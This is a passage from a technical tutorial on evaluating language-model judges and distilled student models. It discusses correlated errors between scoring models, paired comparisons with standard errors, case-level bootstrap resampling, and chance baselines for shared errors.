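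A second scoring model is a weaker check than it seems, because such models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the 84 most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, with the verdicts of three ordinary language models on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0% matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a model similar to Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these errors may reflect doubtful human labels, since 62 of the 72 Jev errors on tests with several raters were on items where the raters had disagreed.

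A steady scorer can still be biased. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest model in Ayyagari's tests, but Zhu found it too lenient on a different task. A developer therefore needs people to score a sample of answers from both the student and the generator.

### Reporting the comparison

The student and its generator answer the same cases, so the comparison should be paired. The smoothing student in the last section corrected 40 of its generator's majority verdicts and spoiled 25, a net gain of 15 cases in 1,000. If a student wins b cases and loses c out of n, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is about

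√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which gives 1.5 points with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 3.1, assuming that no verdicts on the divided cases changed. Treating the two scores as if they came from different cases would widen the interval to run from −2.4 to 5.4. Even the paired result could be luck. The correcting student, with 60 gains and 15 losses, has an interval from 2.8 to 6.2.

These intervals treat the cases as independent. The bootstrap is a more general method. The developer draws cases at random with replacement, keeps every answer from both models for each case drawn, recomputes the gain, repeats this 10,000 times and reports the middle 95% of the results. The method has to resample cases rather than individual answers, because 20 answers to the same case are not independent. For a generator with the ρ of 0.48 found above, resampling individual answers would make the interval for its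 accuracy too narrow by a factor of √(1 + 19ρ), or about 3.2.

If cases come in classes that share an error, the developer should resample whole classes in the bootstrap. Zhu resampled 13 questions, each with all its answers, because answers to the same question share a checklist. If all 60 of the correcting student's gains came from one class, the interval from 2.8 to 6.2 would hold only for that class. When there are several training runs, the developer should resample those too.

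The last figure to report is how far the student's errors overlap its generator's beyond chance, which depends on how chance is calculated. Suppose both models judge 200 landlord cases and 800 others. The generator's majority is wrong on 140 of the landlord cases and 60 of the others, the student's is wrong on 120 and 60, and both are wrong on 150 cases in total. Their overall error rates predict 36 shared errors by chance, while their error rates within each group predict 88.5. Rao and Callison-Burch used a baseline of the second kind, comparing each verdict with the model's rate of giving the same wrong answer on similar items.

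Both baselines are informative for distillation. The two models share 61.5 more errors than the finer baseline predicts, which shows that they tend to fail on the same individual cases. The 52.5 cases between the two baselines come from the trouble both models have with landlords. This is the kind of error that a generator's labels are most likely to pass on, and a report that used only the finer baseline would subtract it as if it were chance.
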